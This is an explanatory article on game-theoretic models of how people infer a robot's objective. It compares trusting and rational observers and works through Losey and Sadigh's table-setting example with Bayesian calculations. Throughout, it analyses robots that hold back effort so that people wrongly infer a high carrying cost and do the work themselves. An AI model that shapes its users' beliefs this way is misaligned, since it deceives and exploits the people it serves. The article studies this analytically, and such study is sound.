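# Simplified models of how people interpret a robot's objective, and when they are justified

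## What does it mean for a person to interpret a robot's objective?

People who work alongside a robot usually can't look up what its designers built it to achieve, so they infer from its movements what it is trying to do and what it will do next. Researchers in human-robot interaction model this inference mathematically, because a robot that shares a kitchen or a road with people plans better if it can predict what they will conclude from its actions. The most complete model comes from game theory and is hard to compute, so researchers also use simpler models, each of which leaves out something about how people might reason.

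Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, give the example of a person who sets a table with a robot's help. The person asks for two plates, and the robot brings one from the kitchen. The person concludes that carrying several plates at once is hard for the robot, and fetches the second. The robot could have carried both, but it brought one so that the person would draw this conclusion and take over some of the carrying. The conclusion would have been sensible if the robot had been trying only to get the table set.

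The person has a model of how the robot's objective affects its actions, and the robot has a model of what the person will conclude from those actions and do next. The person expects a robot whose objective penalizes carrying plates to bring fewer of them. The robot predicts that someone who sees a single plate will conclude that its objective penalizes carrying, and will help. Either model can be wrong while the other is right. In this example, the person misreads the robot's objective, but the robot correctly predicts the person's conclusion and response. The robot's model would be the wrong one if the person assumed that the kitchen had only one clean plate and sat down instead of helping.

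### Objectives, types and beliefs

A robot's objective, or reward function, assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, and the robot picks the actions that maximize the total over time. An observer often knows roughly what goes into the function without knowing how much each part counts. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) write a self-driving car's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as efficiency and distance from other cars, and use the parameter θ (theta) for the weights. A car that puts most weight on distance will brake and merge behind another vehicle, while one that favors efficiency will speed up and cut in. At the dinner table, θ can be a single number, the amount of reward the robot loses by carrying plates. For Huang and colleagues, a passenger understands the car's objective well enough if they have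 a feel for the trade-offs it makes, even if they can't write down the equation.

Each possible value of the information that the robot has and the person lacks is a *type* of robot. The term comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) uses it to cover a player's payoffs, resources and information. A type can therefore include a capability as well as an objective. Harsanyi pointed out that an action a player cannot take is equivalent, in the game, to one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. For example, a robot that cannot carry two plates can be modeled as one that can but would get a very low payoff from doing so, although the difference matters to someone planning to repair its gripper.

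A *belief* is the set of probabilities that the person assigns to the types. Suppose the person considers only two: a robot for which carrying is cheap and a robot for which it is costly. Before the robot does anything, the person thinks the cheap type three times as probable as the costly one. This starting belief is the *prior*. The person also has a view about behaviour. A robot for which carrying is cheap would bring a single plate only one time in ten, and a robot for which carrying is costly would do so nine times in ten. These probabilities of the action, given the type, are the *likelihoods*. Bayes' rule combines them:

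P(type | action) ∝ P(action | type) × P(type)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the person multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then rescales the products to add up to one. Here is the calculation when the robot arrives with one plate.

| Type of robot | Prior | Likelihood of one plate | Prior × likelihood | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying is cheap | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
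| Carrying is costly | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.75 |

One trip to the kitchen has reversed which type the person thinks is more likely. If the robot makes a second trip and again returns with one plate, the person uses the new belief as the prior, and the probability of the costly type rises to about 0.96.

A more suspicious person with the same prior thinks that a robot for which carrying takes little effort would also bring one plate nine times in ten, to get some help. Both likelihoods are now 0.9. The products are 0.675 and 0.225, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, so the person's belief is unchanged. Game theorists call this *pooling*: robots of different types take the same action, so an observer can't use the action to tell them apart. Both people saw the same plate and did the arithmetic correctly, and they differ only in what they expected each type of robot to do.

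Robots with different objectives can pool, or behave identically, without trying to hide those objectives. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a car on an empty motorway keeps to its lane at the speed limit however it weighs efficiency against distance from other cars, so a passenger watching it there would learn nothing about how it merges.

### Working backwards from behaviour

The likelihoods in the table were assumed. A person who meets an unfamiliar robot has no record of how often each type brings one plate, so they need some other way to estimate them. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that people do this by imagining how a sensible agent would plan. Planning goes from a goal to actions, so reasoning back from someone's actions to the goal that would have made them sensible is called *inverse planning*. For example, if someone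 walks all the way round a wall when a gap in it led straight to the door, an observer will doubt that they were going to the door.

The idea rests on what philosophers call the principle of rationality, the expectation that agents choose efficient means to their ends given what they believe. Psychologists have long described this expectation in terms of rewards and costs. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children reason this way about other people's beliefs and desires by the age of five. The principle explains why one plate is informative. An agent that weighs costs against rewards would give up the reward of a second plate on the table only if the cost of carrying it were greater.

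Baker and colleagues do not require the imagined agent to plan perfectly. In their model the probability of an action grows with its expected value:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × expected value of the action)

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best option. When β is zero, it chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always follows the best plan. Suppose β is 1, a robot with a low penalty for carrying gets about 2.2 more units of reward from carrying two plates than one, and a robot with a high penalty gets about 2.2 more from carrying one. Each robot is then nine times as likely to choose its better action as its worse one, which gives the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 in the table. If the person assumes the robot is more consistent and sets β at 2, the ratio rises to about 81 to 1, and seeing a single plate raises the probability of a high penalty to 0.96, which took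 two trips when β was 1. If the person thinks the robot acts at random, seeing it carry one plate doesn't change their estimate.

Inferring a goal is harder than planning for one, because several goals can usually explain the same behaviour. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be wandering erratically towards her destination, she may have changed her mind about it, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to the next errand. Her movements fit all three explanations, so the observer has to rely on a prior about what people usually do. Observers have far less experience of robots, and two observers could reasonably start from very different priors.

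Computer scientists reached the same calculation through *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. Usually a person demonstrates a task and the machine works out what the person was trying to achieve. Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so that the robot acts and the human is the learner. In the strictest version, the learner rules out every θ for which the observed behaviour was not the best available, and treats the remaining ones as equally probable if they were equally probable at the start. A computer can do this, but Huang and colleagues doubt that people can, because someone watching a car does not perceive its path exactly and cannot always tell a perfect manoeuvre from a slightly worse one.

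### When the watcher also acts

So far the person has only watched. At the table, the person and the robot both carry plates, and what each should do depends on what the other does. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, treats this as a two-player game. At every step, the person and the robot each choose an action. Their actions together change the state of the world, and each player receives a reward that may depend on both actions. The players may have different objectives, and neither necessarily knows the other's. Losey and Sadigh study a version in which the robot knows both objectives and the person knows only their own.

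If both objectives were common knowledge, the standard prediction would be a *Nash equilibrium*. Mäler, in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize that went to John Nash, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, describes it as an outcome in which no player can do better by switching strategy, provided that all of them have correct expectations about each other. For example, the robot might fetch the plates while the person lays the cutlery, and neither would gain by joining in the other's task. A game can have several equilibria (the person could fetch and the robot lay), so the players also need some way of settling on the same one. *Complete-information play* is what the robot would do in such an equilibrium with a person who already knew its objective.

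Hidden objectives create a regress. The person's actions depend on how heavily they think the robot's objective penalises carrying, and the robot's actions depend on its estimate of what the person thinks. A person who realises this has to consider what the robot expects them to think, and so on without end. Harsanyi regarded this regress as the main reason the theory of games with hidden objectives had made so little progress.

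He solved this by imagining a lottery before the game starts, which draws each player's type from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player sees only their own type. This one distribution replaces the whole stack of beliefs, since anyone who knows it can work out what every type of every player should believe. The result is a *Bayesian game*, and its solution, a *Bayesian equilibrium*, contains a plan for every type. In the table example, there is one plan for the robot if its objective penalizes carrying lightly, another if it penalizes carrying heavily, and a plan for the person that covers what to do when one plate arrives and when two arrive. Each of the robot's plans has to be the best reply to how the person will respond, and the person's response has to be the best one given a belief they calculate from those same plans.

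In a Bayesian game, the likelihoods are part of the solution rather than fixed numbers as in the table above. Suppose the person takes a single plate as a sign that carrying is hard for the robot, and helps. A robot for which carrying is easy now gains by bringing one plate too. But if it always does so, a single plate is no longer evidence that carrying is hard, so the person goes back to the prior and may stop helping. The robot then has no reason to hold back. In an equilibrium, neither the person nor the robot can gain by changing strategy alone, perhaps because the robot for which carrying is easy brings one plate only some of the time.

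Dragan gives several reasons not to model people as if they solved the full game. The computation is intractable. When the two objectives differ, there will be many equilibria, so even a robot that had found all of them would not know which one the person was using. She also doubts that people make everyday decisions this way. Harsanyi's lottery also requires the players to know the distribution of types. Someone who has just unpacked their first household robot doesn't come close to knowing it, though traders in an established market might.

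### Why the robot's model of the person matters

The choice of model matters because it can change what the robot should do. In Losey and Sadigh's example, the robot should bring two plates if it models the person as someone who cannot be misled, but one if it models the person as trusting. The robot's objective, its abilities and the kitchen are the same in both cases.

Driving offers an example with no hidden objective. Dragan describes autonomous cars that treat other drivers as moving obstacles to avoid. Such a car may never merge onto a busy motorway, or may sit at a four-way stop while everyone else goes. Her group instead gave a car a model in which the human driver takes the car's plan as given and responds in the way that best serves their own objective. This car sometimes merged in front of people because it predicted that they would slow down. At an intersection where it did better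 by letting the other driver go first, it backed up a little, which made it safer for the other driver to proceed. The car backed up because of its calculation of what the human would do next, and nobody had programmed this behavior as a signal.

### Three assumptions

The person who sees one plate and concludes that the robot's objective penalizes carrying relies on three assumptions, each of which enters the calculation at a different place.

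- **The robot pursues an objective.** Without this the person has no grounds for expecting the two types to behave differently. A robot with a faulty gripper, or one that brings a random number of plates, gives a single plate roughly the same likelihood under either type.
- **It does not act to shape my belief.** This is the narrow sense in which Losey and Sadigh use the word "trust". The person works out the likelihoods as if each type of robot followed complete-information play, with no thought for what its actions might lead anyone to conclude. The suspicious person with the two likelihoods of 0.9 had dropped this assumption and kept the others.
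- **I update correctly.** The person has to hold a prior, distinguish the actions that matter, and combine the numbers as Bayes' rule requires. Someone who jumps from 0.25 to certainty after one plate has gone wrong here, even if their view of robots is accurate.

The *trusting model* assumes that the robot pursues an objective and does not act to shape beliefs. The *rational model* drops the second assumption but requires much more of the person's reasoning. Either model can fail for a particular person and robot.

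It can be hard to tell from a person's guesses which assumption has failed. Huang and colleagues compare two imperfect learners. One believes that the robot's behaviour is noisy and only roughly follows its objective. The other believes that the behaviour is optimal but cannot judge exactly how much reward two similar trajectories would earn. Both learners update their beliefs by the same formula. A person who guesses hesitantly about the plates might therefore doubt that the robot pursues its objective consistently, or might have no such doubt but find the trajectories hard to compare.

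## How does the trusting model simplify the fully rational one?

The trusting and rational models differ only in what the person expects each type of robot to do. Losey and Sadigh define this difference precisely by writing four models of the person in the same notation and giving the robot's best plan for each.

In the equations below, x₀ is the starting situation, such as an empty table. The robot's full sequence of actions is uᵣ, and the human's is uₕ. Their total rewards are Rᵣ and Rₕ, the parameters of their objectives are θᵣ and θₕ, and the human's belief about θᵣ is b. "Arg max" means the actions that maximize the quantity that follows. A superscript capital letter shows which model a plan belongs to.

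### Four models of the person

Suppose first that the person already knows θᵣ. Each side then chooses the best reply to the other's plan, which gives a Nash equilibrium (N):

Robot: uᵣᴺ = arg max Rᵣ(x₀, uᵣ, uₕᴺ(θᵣ, θₕ), θᵣ)

Person: uₕᴺ = arg max Rₕ(x₀, uᵣᴺ(θᵣ, θₕ), uₕ, θₕ)

Each line depends on the solution to the other, so a solver has to find both plans together. The robot's plan, uᵣᴺ, is the one it would follow in a game with complete information. Losey and Sadigh call a robot that follows this plan "conservative" because it never exploits what the person doesn't know.

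The second model goes to the opposite extreme, and the robot is optimistic (O). It assumes that it can teach the person any objective it likes, written θ′:

Robot: uᵣᴼ = arg max Rᵣ(x₀, uᵣ, uₕᴼ(θ′, θₕ), θᵣ)

Person: uₕᴼ = arg max Rₕ(x₀, uᵣᴺ(θ′, θₕ), uₕ, θₕ)

The robot still earns reward according to its true θᵣ, but the person responds as if the parameter were θ′. A robot that benefits from help can choose a θ′ at which the person does all the carrying. The equations don't model how the person comes to believe in θ′, and they allow the robot to act in ways that would reveal its parameter isn't θ′.

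In the rational model (B, for Bayesian), the person is uncertain about θᵣ and knows that the robot plans around that uncertainty:

Robot: uᵣᴮ = arg max Rᵣ(x₀, uᵣ, uₕᴮ(b, θₕ), θᵣ)

Person: uₕᴮ = arg max E[Rₕ(x₀, uᵣᴮ(θ, θₕ), uₕ, θₕ)]

E is the average over all values of θ, weighted by their probabilities in b. The person works out what every type of robot would do and picks the actions that do best on average.

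The trusting person (T) does the same, with a different idea of what each type would do:

Robot: uᵣᵀ = arg max Rᵣ(x₀, uᵣ, uₕᵀ(b, θₕ), θᵣ)

Person: uₕᵀ = arg max E[Rₕ(x₀, uᵣᴺ(θ, θₕ), uₕ, θₕ)]

The trusting model changes the fully rational one only by replacing uᵣᴮ with uᵣᴺ inside the person's average. The robot's own equation keeps its form, so the robot still takes the person's belief into account, but the person no longer expects it to.

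The two extreme models are special cases of the trusting model. When b puts all its weight on one value, the trusting person has nothing to average over. They behave like someone who knows the objective if that value is the true θᵣ, and like someone who has been taught that value if it is not.

### What the substitution changes

The substitution changes how the person predicts the robot's next action and how they interpret its last one, because both depend on what they expect the robot to do. The person still updates by Bayes' rule, but the likelihoods now come from complete-information play.

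Suppose the likelihoods of a single plate in the earlier table (0.9 for a robot with a high carrying cost, 0.1 for one with a low cost) describe complete-information play, and the prior for a high cost is still 0.25. A rational person also considers that the low-cost robot might hold a plate back, and concludes, say, that it brings one plate three times in ten. Multiplying prior by likelihood now gives 0.225 for each type, so the rational person puts the probability of a high cost at 0.5, while the trusting person puts it at 0.75.

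The trusting person's position is odd, because the plan uᵣᴺ is right for a robot facing someone who knows θᵣ, and the trusting person knows that they don't. Their position is consistent if they think the robot is unaware of their ignorance or ignores it, but more likely the question never occurs to them. Trust in this sense doesn't require the person to think the robot is kind or shares their objective. Someone can be sure that a robot would rather leave all the carrying to them and still take its single plate at face value.

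### Strategic depth and accurate updating

The trusting model simplifies the person's strategic reasoning but still allows them to update their beliefs perfectly. A modeller can also simplify the updating alone, because a suspicious person may update clumsily.

Suppose some people in the example move only half as far from the prior as Bayes' rule requires. The table gives the probability each person assigns to a high carrying cost after one trip.

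| What the person expects | How they update | Robot brings one plate | Robot brings two plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-information play | Exactly | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Complete-information play | Half as far | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Some holding back | Exactly | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Some holding back | Half as far | 0.38 | 0.15 |

After seeing one plate, a trusting person who updates too little and a rational person who updates exactly have the same belief, so an experimenter who only showed people one plate could not tell them apart. Showing them two plates would separate them. Both expect that a robot with a high carrying cost would not bring two very often, but only the person who updates too little stays near the prior after seeing two.

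Losey and Sadigh leave the updating rule open. Their formulation allows Bayesian inference, but in their simulations the trusting person holds a single best guess at θᵣ instead of a full belief. After each action, the person compares what the robot did with what it would have done in the complete-information game if the current guess were correct. The person then adjusts the guess by gradient descent, moving it in the direction that reduces the mismatch. The learning rate sets how far each observation moves the guess, and at a rate of zero the guess never changes.

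Such a rule also avoids a problem with exact updating. Complete-information play often prescribes a single action for each value of θ. If the robot takes an action that isn't prescribed for any value of θ, every likelihood is zero, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. This can plausibly happen, because a robot that plans around someone's beliefs has reason to do things it would never do for a well-informed partner. A modeller who wants the trusting person to be Bayesian therefore has to allow for some noise in the robot's behaviour, as Baker and colleagues did with β.

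### From a game to a planning problem

The substitution also makes the robot's problem easier to compute. In the rational model, the robot's plan and the person's expectations depend on each other, so the robot can't calculate either one first. In the trusting model, the person's expectations come from uᵣᴺ, which the robot can calculate from the two reward functions before it decides anything. The robot's problem is then a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a single agent making a series of choices. This process needs a *state*, a summary of everything in the present that is relevant to what happens next.

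For the trusting model, Losey and Sadigh use the state s = (x, θₕ, b), where x is the current situation in the world, θₕ is the human's objective, and b is the human's belief. The robot can then predict the next state in four steps.

1. It solves the known-objective game for every possible value of θ, which gives uᵣᴺ(θ, θₕ) for each.
2. It averages over those values with the weights in b and finds the person's best reply. The part of that reply that belongs to the present moment is the person's next action.
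3. It puts that action and its own candidate action into the rules of the task, which give the next situation x.
4. It applies the person's updating rule to its own candidate action, which gives the next b. The human's objective θₕ stays as it was.

Everything in these steps depends on the current state and the robot's action, so the person has in effect become part of the environment. The robot can work backwards from the end of the task. If V(s) is the most reward it can still collect from state s, then

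V(s) = max [rᵣ(x, uᵣ, uₕ(s), θᵣ) + V(s′)]

where rᵣ is the reward for the present step, uᵣ and uₕ(s) are the two actions at that step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the robot's possible actions. After the last step there is nothing left to collect, so V is zero. A robot that can bring zero, one or two plates compares three numbers at each state.

In this model, the person and the robot act at the same moment, so a single plate cannot affect what the person does on that trip, but it can affect the next trip through b. A robot that maximizes its own reward may therefore accept a worse result now for a more useful belief later, even though it gets no reward for influencing anyone. Losey and Sadigh compare the interaction to an underactuated machine, which has fewer motors than moving parts and so can move some parts only through others.

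*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes the same circular dependence with the roles reversed, so that the person knows the objective and the robot has to infer it. The person favours actions that lead to good results, and the results depend partly on what the robot will learn from the action. What the robot learns depends in turn on how likely the person was to choose that action. At each stage of the backward calculation, a solver has to find action probabilities and interpretations that are consistent with each other, and there may be several such pairs.

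A "literal" robot avoids this by assuming that the person acts as though the robot already knew the objective, which is the trusting person's assumption in reverse. Anyone who assumes that nobody is trying to influence them will miss helpful hints as well as manipulation. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person wants soup while the robot believes they are making salad, so the person waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects people to take its uncertainty into account infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup. The literal robot sees the same pause but doesn't work out the recipe. In their simulations with four recipes and a fairly consistent simulated person, teams with the literal robot made the right meal 46% of the time, compared with 97% for teams with the other robot.

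### What is still expensive

The reduction removes one layer of equilibrium, but the robot still has to find an equilibrium of the known-objective game for every value of θ. Losey and Sadigh note that computing Nash equilibria quickly becomes infeasible when states and actions have many dimensions. They propose modeling the person as trusting but short-sighted, an approximation that would not require computing any equilibrium.

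Losey and Sadigh also assume that when the known-objective game has several equilibria, the person and the robot coordinate on the same one. If the person expects a different equilibrium from the one the robot calculated, the robot will mispredict both what the person does and what they learn.

The state also grows quickly with the number of robot types. With two types, the belief is a single number, and rounding it to the nearest hundredth leaves 101 possible beliefs. With three types there are 5,151, and with ten types more than four trillion. Practical methods avoid listing every belief, and a designer who wants to include many possible objectives will need one of them.

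Finally, b is in the person's head, but the robot can calculate it if it knows the person's prior and updating rule, since both of them have seen the same actions. If the robot has either of these wrong, its solution to the decision process will be correct only for someone with a different prior or updating rule.

### Some objective, or the announced one?

The trusting person assumes that the robot pursues some objective, but doesn't assume which one. People often hear what a robot is for before they see it act, and someone who assumes that the robot pursues the objective it has announced makes a stronger assumption. In this framework, that assumption is the limiting case in which the prior is concentrated on a single value of θ.

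Suppose a robot has announced that carrying is costly for it, and the person gives this a probability of 0.95. Under complete-information play, a low-cost robot brings two plates nine times in ten and a high-cost robot one time in ten. If the robot then brings two plates, the probability of a low cost rises from 0.05 to 0.32. If it does so again, the probability reaches 0.81, and the person now thinks the announcement was probably false. But if the person started with a probability of exactly 1, a low cost has a prior of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero, so the person's belief stays the same however many times the robot brings two plates.

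The two assumptions can therefore fail separately. For example, a robot may pursue a stable objective that its maker described wrongly. The trusting person will discover the error by watching the robot, as long as it isn't trying to shape what they conclude. Someone who is certain that the maker's announcement is correct won't discover it.

### Credulous listeners

Economists had studied naive audiences well before roboticists did. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) analyses a sender who knows some fact, such as what a share will be worth, and reports a number to an audience. The sender wants the audience to act as if the true number were higher. Some listeners are strategic and work out what the report means in equilibrium. Others are fully naive and believe the reported number.

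In the simplest example, the sender wants to bias the average response and exaggerates by the desired bias divided by the share of naive listeners. If the sender wants the average response to be 1 unit too high and a quarter of the audience is naive, the report is 4 units too high. The strategic listeners subtract 4 and learn the truth, while the naive ones are wrong by 4. The fewer naive listeners there are, the further each of them is misled. The result requires a quantity with no upper limit, because otherwise the sender eventually runs out of larger numbers to report.

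A naive listener ignores the sender's objective and interprets messages by a fixed rule from outside the game, such as a general expectation that people tell the truth. A trusting person has no such rule and must derive an action's meaning from the rewards. If the plates were stacked beside the table instead of in the kitchen, bringing them one at a time would reduce the reward only slightly, and the trusting person would learn less from seeing one brought.

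The two kinds of naivety coincide in one case that Kartik and colleagues consider, where lying directly lowers the sender's payoff. The sender would gain nothing by lying to a listener who already knew the truth, so it would report honestly. A trusting listener expects this behaviour and therefore takes the report literally. If messages have no direct effect on the sender's payoff, a sender facing a fully informed listener has no reason to prefer one message to another. Complete-information play then gives the words no meaning, and the trusting listener learns nothing from them. So the trusting model does not on its own predict that people will believe a robot's announcements. A modeller who thinks people do believe them has to put that into the prior or include a penalty for lying in the robot's payoff.

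### Cursed players

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, describe a different mistake. Their players correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. In their example, a seller offers a used car for $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. At that price only the owner of a lemon wants to sell. A fully "cursed" buyer sees no connection between the seller's willingness to sell and the car's quality, so they value the car at $1,500, the average of the two possibilities, and buy it.

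The parameter χ (chi) measures the strength of the mistake, from 0 for a fully rational player to 1 for a fully cursed one. After an action, the player's belief is

belief in type = [(1 − χ) × P(action | type) / P(action) + χ] × prior

where P(action) is how often the action occurs across all types. When χ is 0 this is Bayes' rule, and when χ is 1 the belief stays at the prior.

Suppose a robot with a low carrying cost really does bring one plate three times in ten. After seeing one plate, the rational person gives a high cost a probability of 0.5, someone with χ at one half gives it 0.375, a fully cursed person stays at 0.25, and the trusting person goes up to 0.75. The cursed person therefore learns too little from the plate, and the trusting person learns too much. A cursed person still correctly expects a single plate on 45% of first trips, while the trusting person expects one on 30%.

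Modelling an inattentive user as cursed, in the original sense of the term, makes no difference in Losey and Sadigh's game. Eyster and Rabin prove that cursed and rational players have the same equilibria when knowing another player's type would not change anyone's estimate of their own payoff from a given set of actions. This condition fails for the car buyer, whose payoff depends directon the car's hidden quality. It holds for the person at the table, whose reward Rₕ depends on what the robot does but does not include θᵣ. If that person knows that robots that start with one plate tend to bring none afterwards, they can plan just as well without knowing why.

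This result relies on treating a plan for the whole task as a single action. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the idea to games with several stages, where players choose at each stage. In that setting, a person who fails to learn from the robot's first trip could be mistaken about its second.

### A ladder with a tall bottom step

*Level-k* models limit how many times people reason about each other's reasoning. A level-0 player does something unstrategic, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys experiments in which people's first responses to a game depart systematically from equilibrium. Models of this kind often predict those responses better than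 equilibrium does.

The trusting model has similar levels of reasoning. Complete-information play is the lowest level. The trusting person replies to that play, and the robot plans its reply to the trusting person. A person who saw through this robot would be one level higher. The rational model has no highest level, because everyone's plan is already the best reply to everyone else's.

The bottom steps are very different, though. Complete-information play is a Nash equilibrium, so the trusting person can reason without limit about a game in which everyone knows everyone's objective, and their reasoning is limited only when it concerns their own beliefs. A level-1 person reasons much less and just responds to an unstrategic robot. Level-k models drop the requirement that people's expectations of each other be correct, even when nothing is hidden. They can also handle hidden information. Crawford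 and Iriberri (2007) extended the approach to auctions in which bidders have private information, and compared its predictions with those of ordinary and cursed equilibrium. A level-k version of the trusting person would need less computation, but the modeller would have to decide what an unstrategic robot does with a pile of plates, and that decision would determine what the person learns from seeing a pile.

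### Expecting the best of a partner

A related assumption appears in research on teamwork, where the hidden preferences belong to the person. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, study a robot that must learn which jobs its partner would rather do. Their method, the Bayesian Learner, models the partner as choosing each action in the expectation that the robot will make the best possible complementary move:

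P(person's action | θₕ) ∝ exp(β × team reward if the robot responds ideally)

The robot uses these likelihoods to update its belief about θₕ. In the tidying task, some objects are so heavy that both partners have to choose them at the same time. An optimistic person goes for a heavy object whenever that would be the best choice with help, while a more cautious person allows for the chance that their partner won't help. A robot that mistakes one for the other will misread the person's preferences.

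The assumption resembles trust because the person doesn't consider how the robot's uncertainty might affect its behaviour. It is false at the start, because a robot that hasn't learned the person's preferences can't reliably make the ideal move. Zhao and colleagues compared the Bayesian Learner, which relies on this assumption, with the method of Fisac and colleagues, in which the robot expects people to choose actions partly for what they teach. In a pilot with five participants, teams using the Bayesian Learner earned 72% of the best possible reward in the final round, against 48% for teams using the teaching model. Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests because there were so few participants, and the difference may not appear in a larger group.

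## When do the two models predict the same behaviour?

Losey and Sadigh work through the plate example numerically, using two priors over the robot's carrying cost. The trusting and rational models predict the same actions under one prior but different actions under the other, where the trusting person gets half the reward.

### The plate game in numbers

The game has two rounds, and in each round the robot and the person can each bring zero, one or two plates. A player who brings u plates in a round loses u² times their own θ in reward, so they lose four times as much for bringing two plates as for bringing one. At the end, each player gets one unit of reward for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Losey and Sadigh also set a prohibitive penalty for both players carrying plates in the same round, so only one carries at a time. The person's θₕ is 0.25 and the robot's θᵣ is 0.2,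 but the person doesn't know θᵣ.

Suppose first that the robot does all the carrying. In each round it earns 2 − 4θᵣ for bringing two plates, 1 − θᵣ for one and 0 for none. Two plates are better than one if θᵣ is below 1/3, and one is better than none if θᵣ is below 1. With θᵣ at 0.2, the robot brings two plates in both rounds and earns 4 − 8θᵣ, or 2.4. The person carries nothing and earns 4.

Now suppose the person takes over in the second round if the robot brings only one plate in the first. The person brings two plates, which earns them 2 − 1 = 1, compared with 0.75 for bringing one. The robot earns 3 − θᵣ, because three plates reach the table and it carried one of them. This is more than 4 − 8θᵣ whenever θᵣ is above 1/7. When θᵣ is 0.2, the robot earns 2.8 by bringing one plate and 2.4 by doing all the work.

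| Robot's cost θᵣ | Plates in round one, acting alone | Plates in round one, if bringing one makes the person take over |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/7 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/7 to 1/3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 0 |

Robots between 1/7 and 1/3 are imitators. They bring one plate because a robot with a higher carrying cost would do so.

The trusting person expects the robot to behave as in the middle column, so they conclude from one plate that θᵣ is between 1/3 and 1. The rational person expects the right-hand column and concludes only that θᵣ is between 1/7 and 1. The first prior is uniform between 0 and 1.5, so their average estimates are the midpoints of these ranges, 2/3 for the trusting person and 4/7 for the rational one. In Losey and Sadigh's account, the person takes over if they conclude from one plate that θᵣ is above 1/3, the point at which a robot acting alone switches from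 two plates to one. Both estimates are well above 1/3, so both people take over.

The second prior is a Boltzmann distribution with parameter 0.1, which makes low costs much more likely than high ones. The trusting person's estimate after one plate is 0.43, still high enough for them to take over. The rational person's estimate is 0.22, which is too low, so the robot gains nothing by holding back and brings two plates in each round.

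| Prior | Model of the person | Robot's plates by round | Person's plates by round | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Trusting | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Uniform | Rational | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Boltzmann | Trusting | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Boltzmann | Rational | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |

Trust therefore reduces the person's reward only under the Boltzmann prior, where they earn 2 instead of 4. Under the uniform prior, the rational person knows that some robots that bring one plate are imitators, but takes over anyway because most are not. They would have earned 4 if they had known θᵣ, so under this prior they lose reward because they don't know the robot's cost, and reasoning more carefully about its motives doesn't help.

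### How many robots are imitating?

Losey and Sadigh don't report how common the imitators are, but the share follows from their thresholds. Under the uniform prior, robots that bring one plate cover the range from 1/7 to 1, a width of 6/7. The imitators cover a width of 4/21, so they make up 2/9 of the robots that bring one plate.

The same calculation for the Boltzmann prior requires guessing the exact formula. The natural reading is a probability density proportional to exp(−θᵣ/0.1), under which the imitators make up about 85%. This reproduces the published estimate of 0.43 for the trusting person, but gives about 0.24 for the rational person instead of the published 0.22. The discrepancy doesn't affect what the rational person does, because 0.24 and 0.22 are both below 1/3.

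The share of imitators also determines how far apart the two estimates are:

trusting estimate − rational estimate = share of imitators × (average θᵣ of the honest robots − average θᵣ of the imitators)

Here, the honest robots are those that would bring one plate even if nobody drew a conclusion from it. Under the uniform prior, the difference is 2/9 × (0.67 − 0.24), or about 0.10. Under the Boltzmann prior, it is 0.85 × (0.43 − 0.21), or about 0.19.

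Imitators are only somewhat more common under the Boltzmann prior, at 20% of all robots compared with 13% under the uniform prior. Honest one-plate robots change more, falling from 44% under the uniform prior to less than 4% under the Boltzmann prior. A person who sees one plate needs to know the ratio of imitators to honest one-plate robots, which the overall share of imitators doesn't provide.

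### Equal beliefs and equal actions

The plate game is close to what economists call a signalling game. In such a game, as Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games*, an informed player acts and an uninformed player responds after drawing a conclusion. For two types of robot, Bayes' rule is easiest to read as odds:

P(costly | action) / P(cheap | action) = [P(action | costly) / P(action | cheap)] × [P(costly) / P(cheap)]

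The fraction in the first pair of square brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If a trusting person and a rational person share a prior, they hold the same belief after an action exactly when they assign that action the same likelihood ratio. In the earlier example with two types of robot, the ratio for one plate was 9 for the trusting person (0.9 to 0.1) and 3 for the rational person (0.9 to 0.3).

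The two people can disagree about the likelihoods and still agree on their ratio. Suppose the rational person thinks that strategic robots of both types bring one plate half as often as the trusting person expects. The likelihoods are then 0.45 and 0.05, the ratio is still 9, and both people reach the same belief. With more than two types, the ratio has to match for every pair of types that have nonzero prior probability.

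The beliefs may also agree after one action and differ after another. In the numerical game, both people conclude that θᵣ is above 1 if the robot brings no plates. If it brings two, the trusting person concludes that θᵣ is below 1/3, while the rational person concludes that it is below 1/7, because a robot between those values would have brought only one. The rational person therefore learns less than the trusting person from one plate and more from two.

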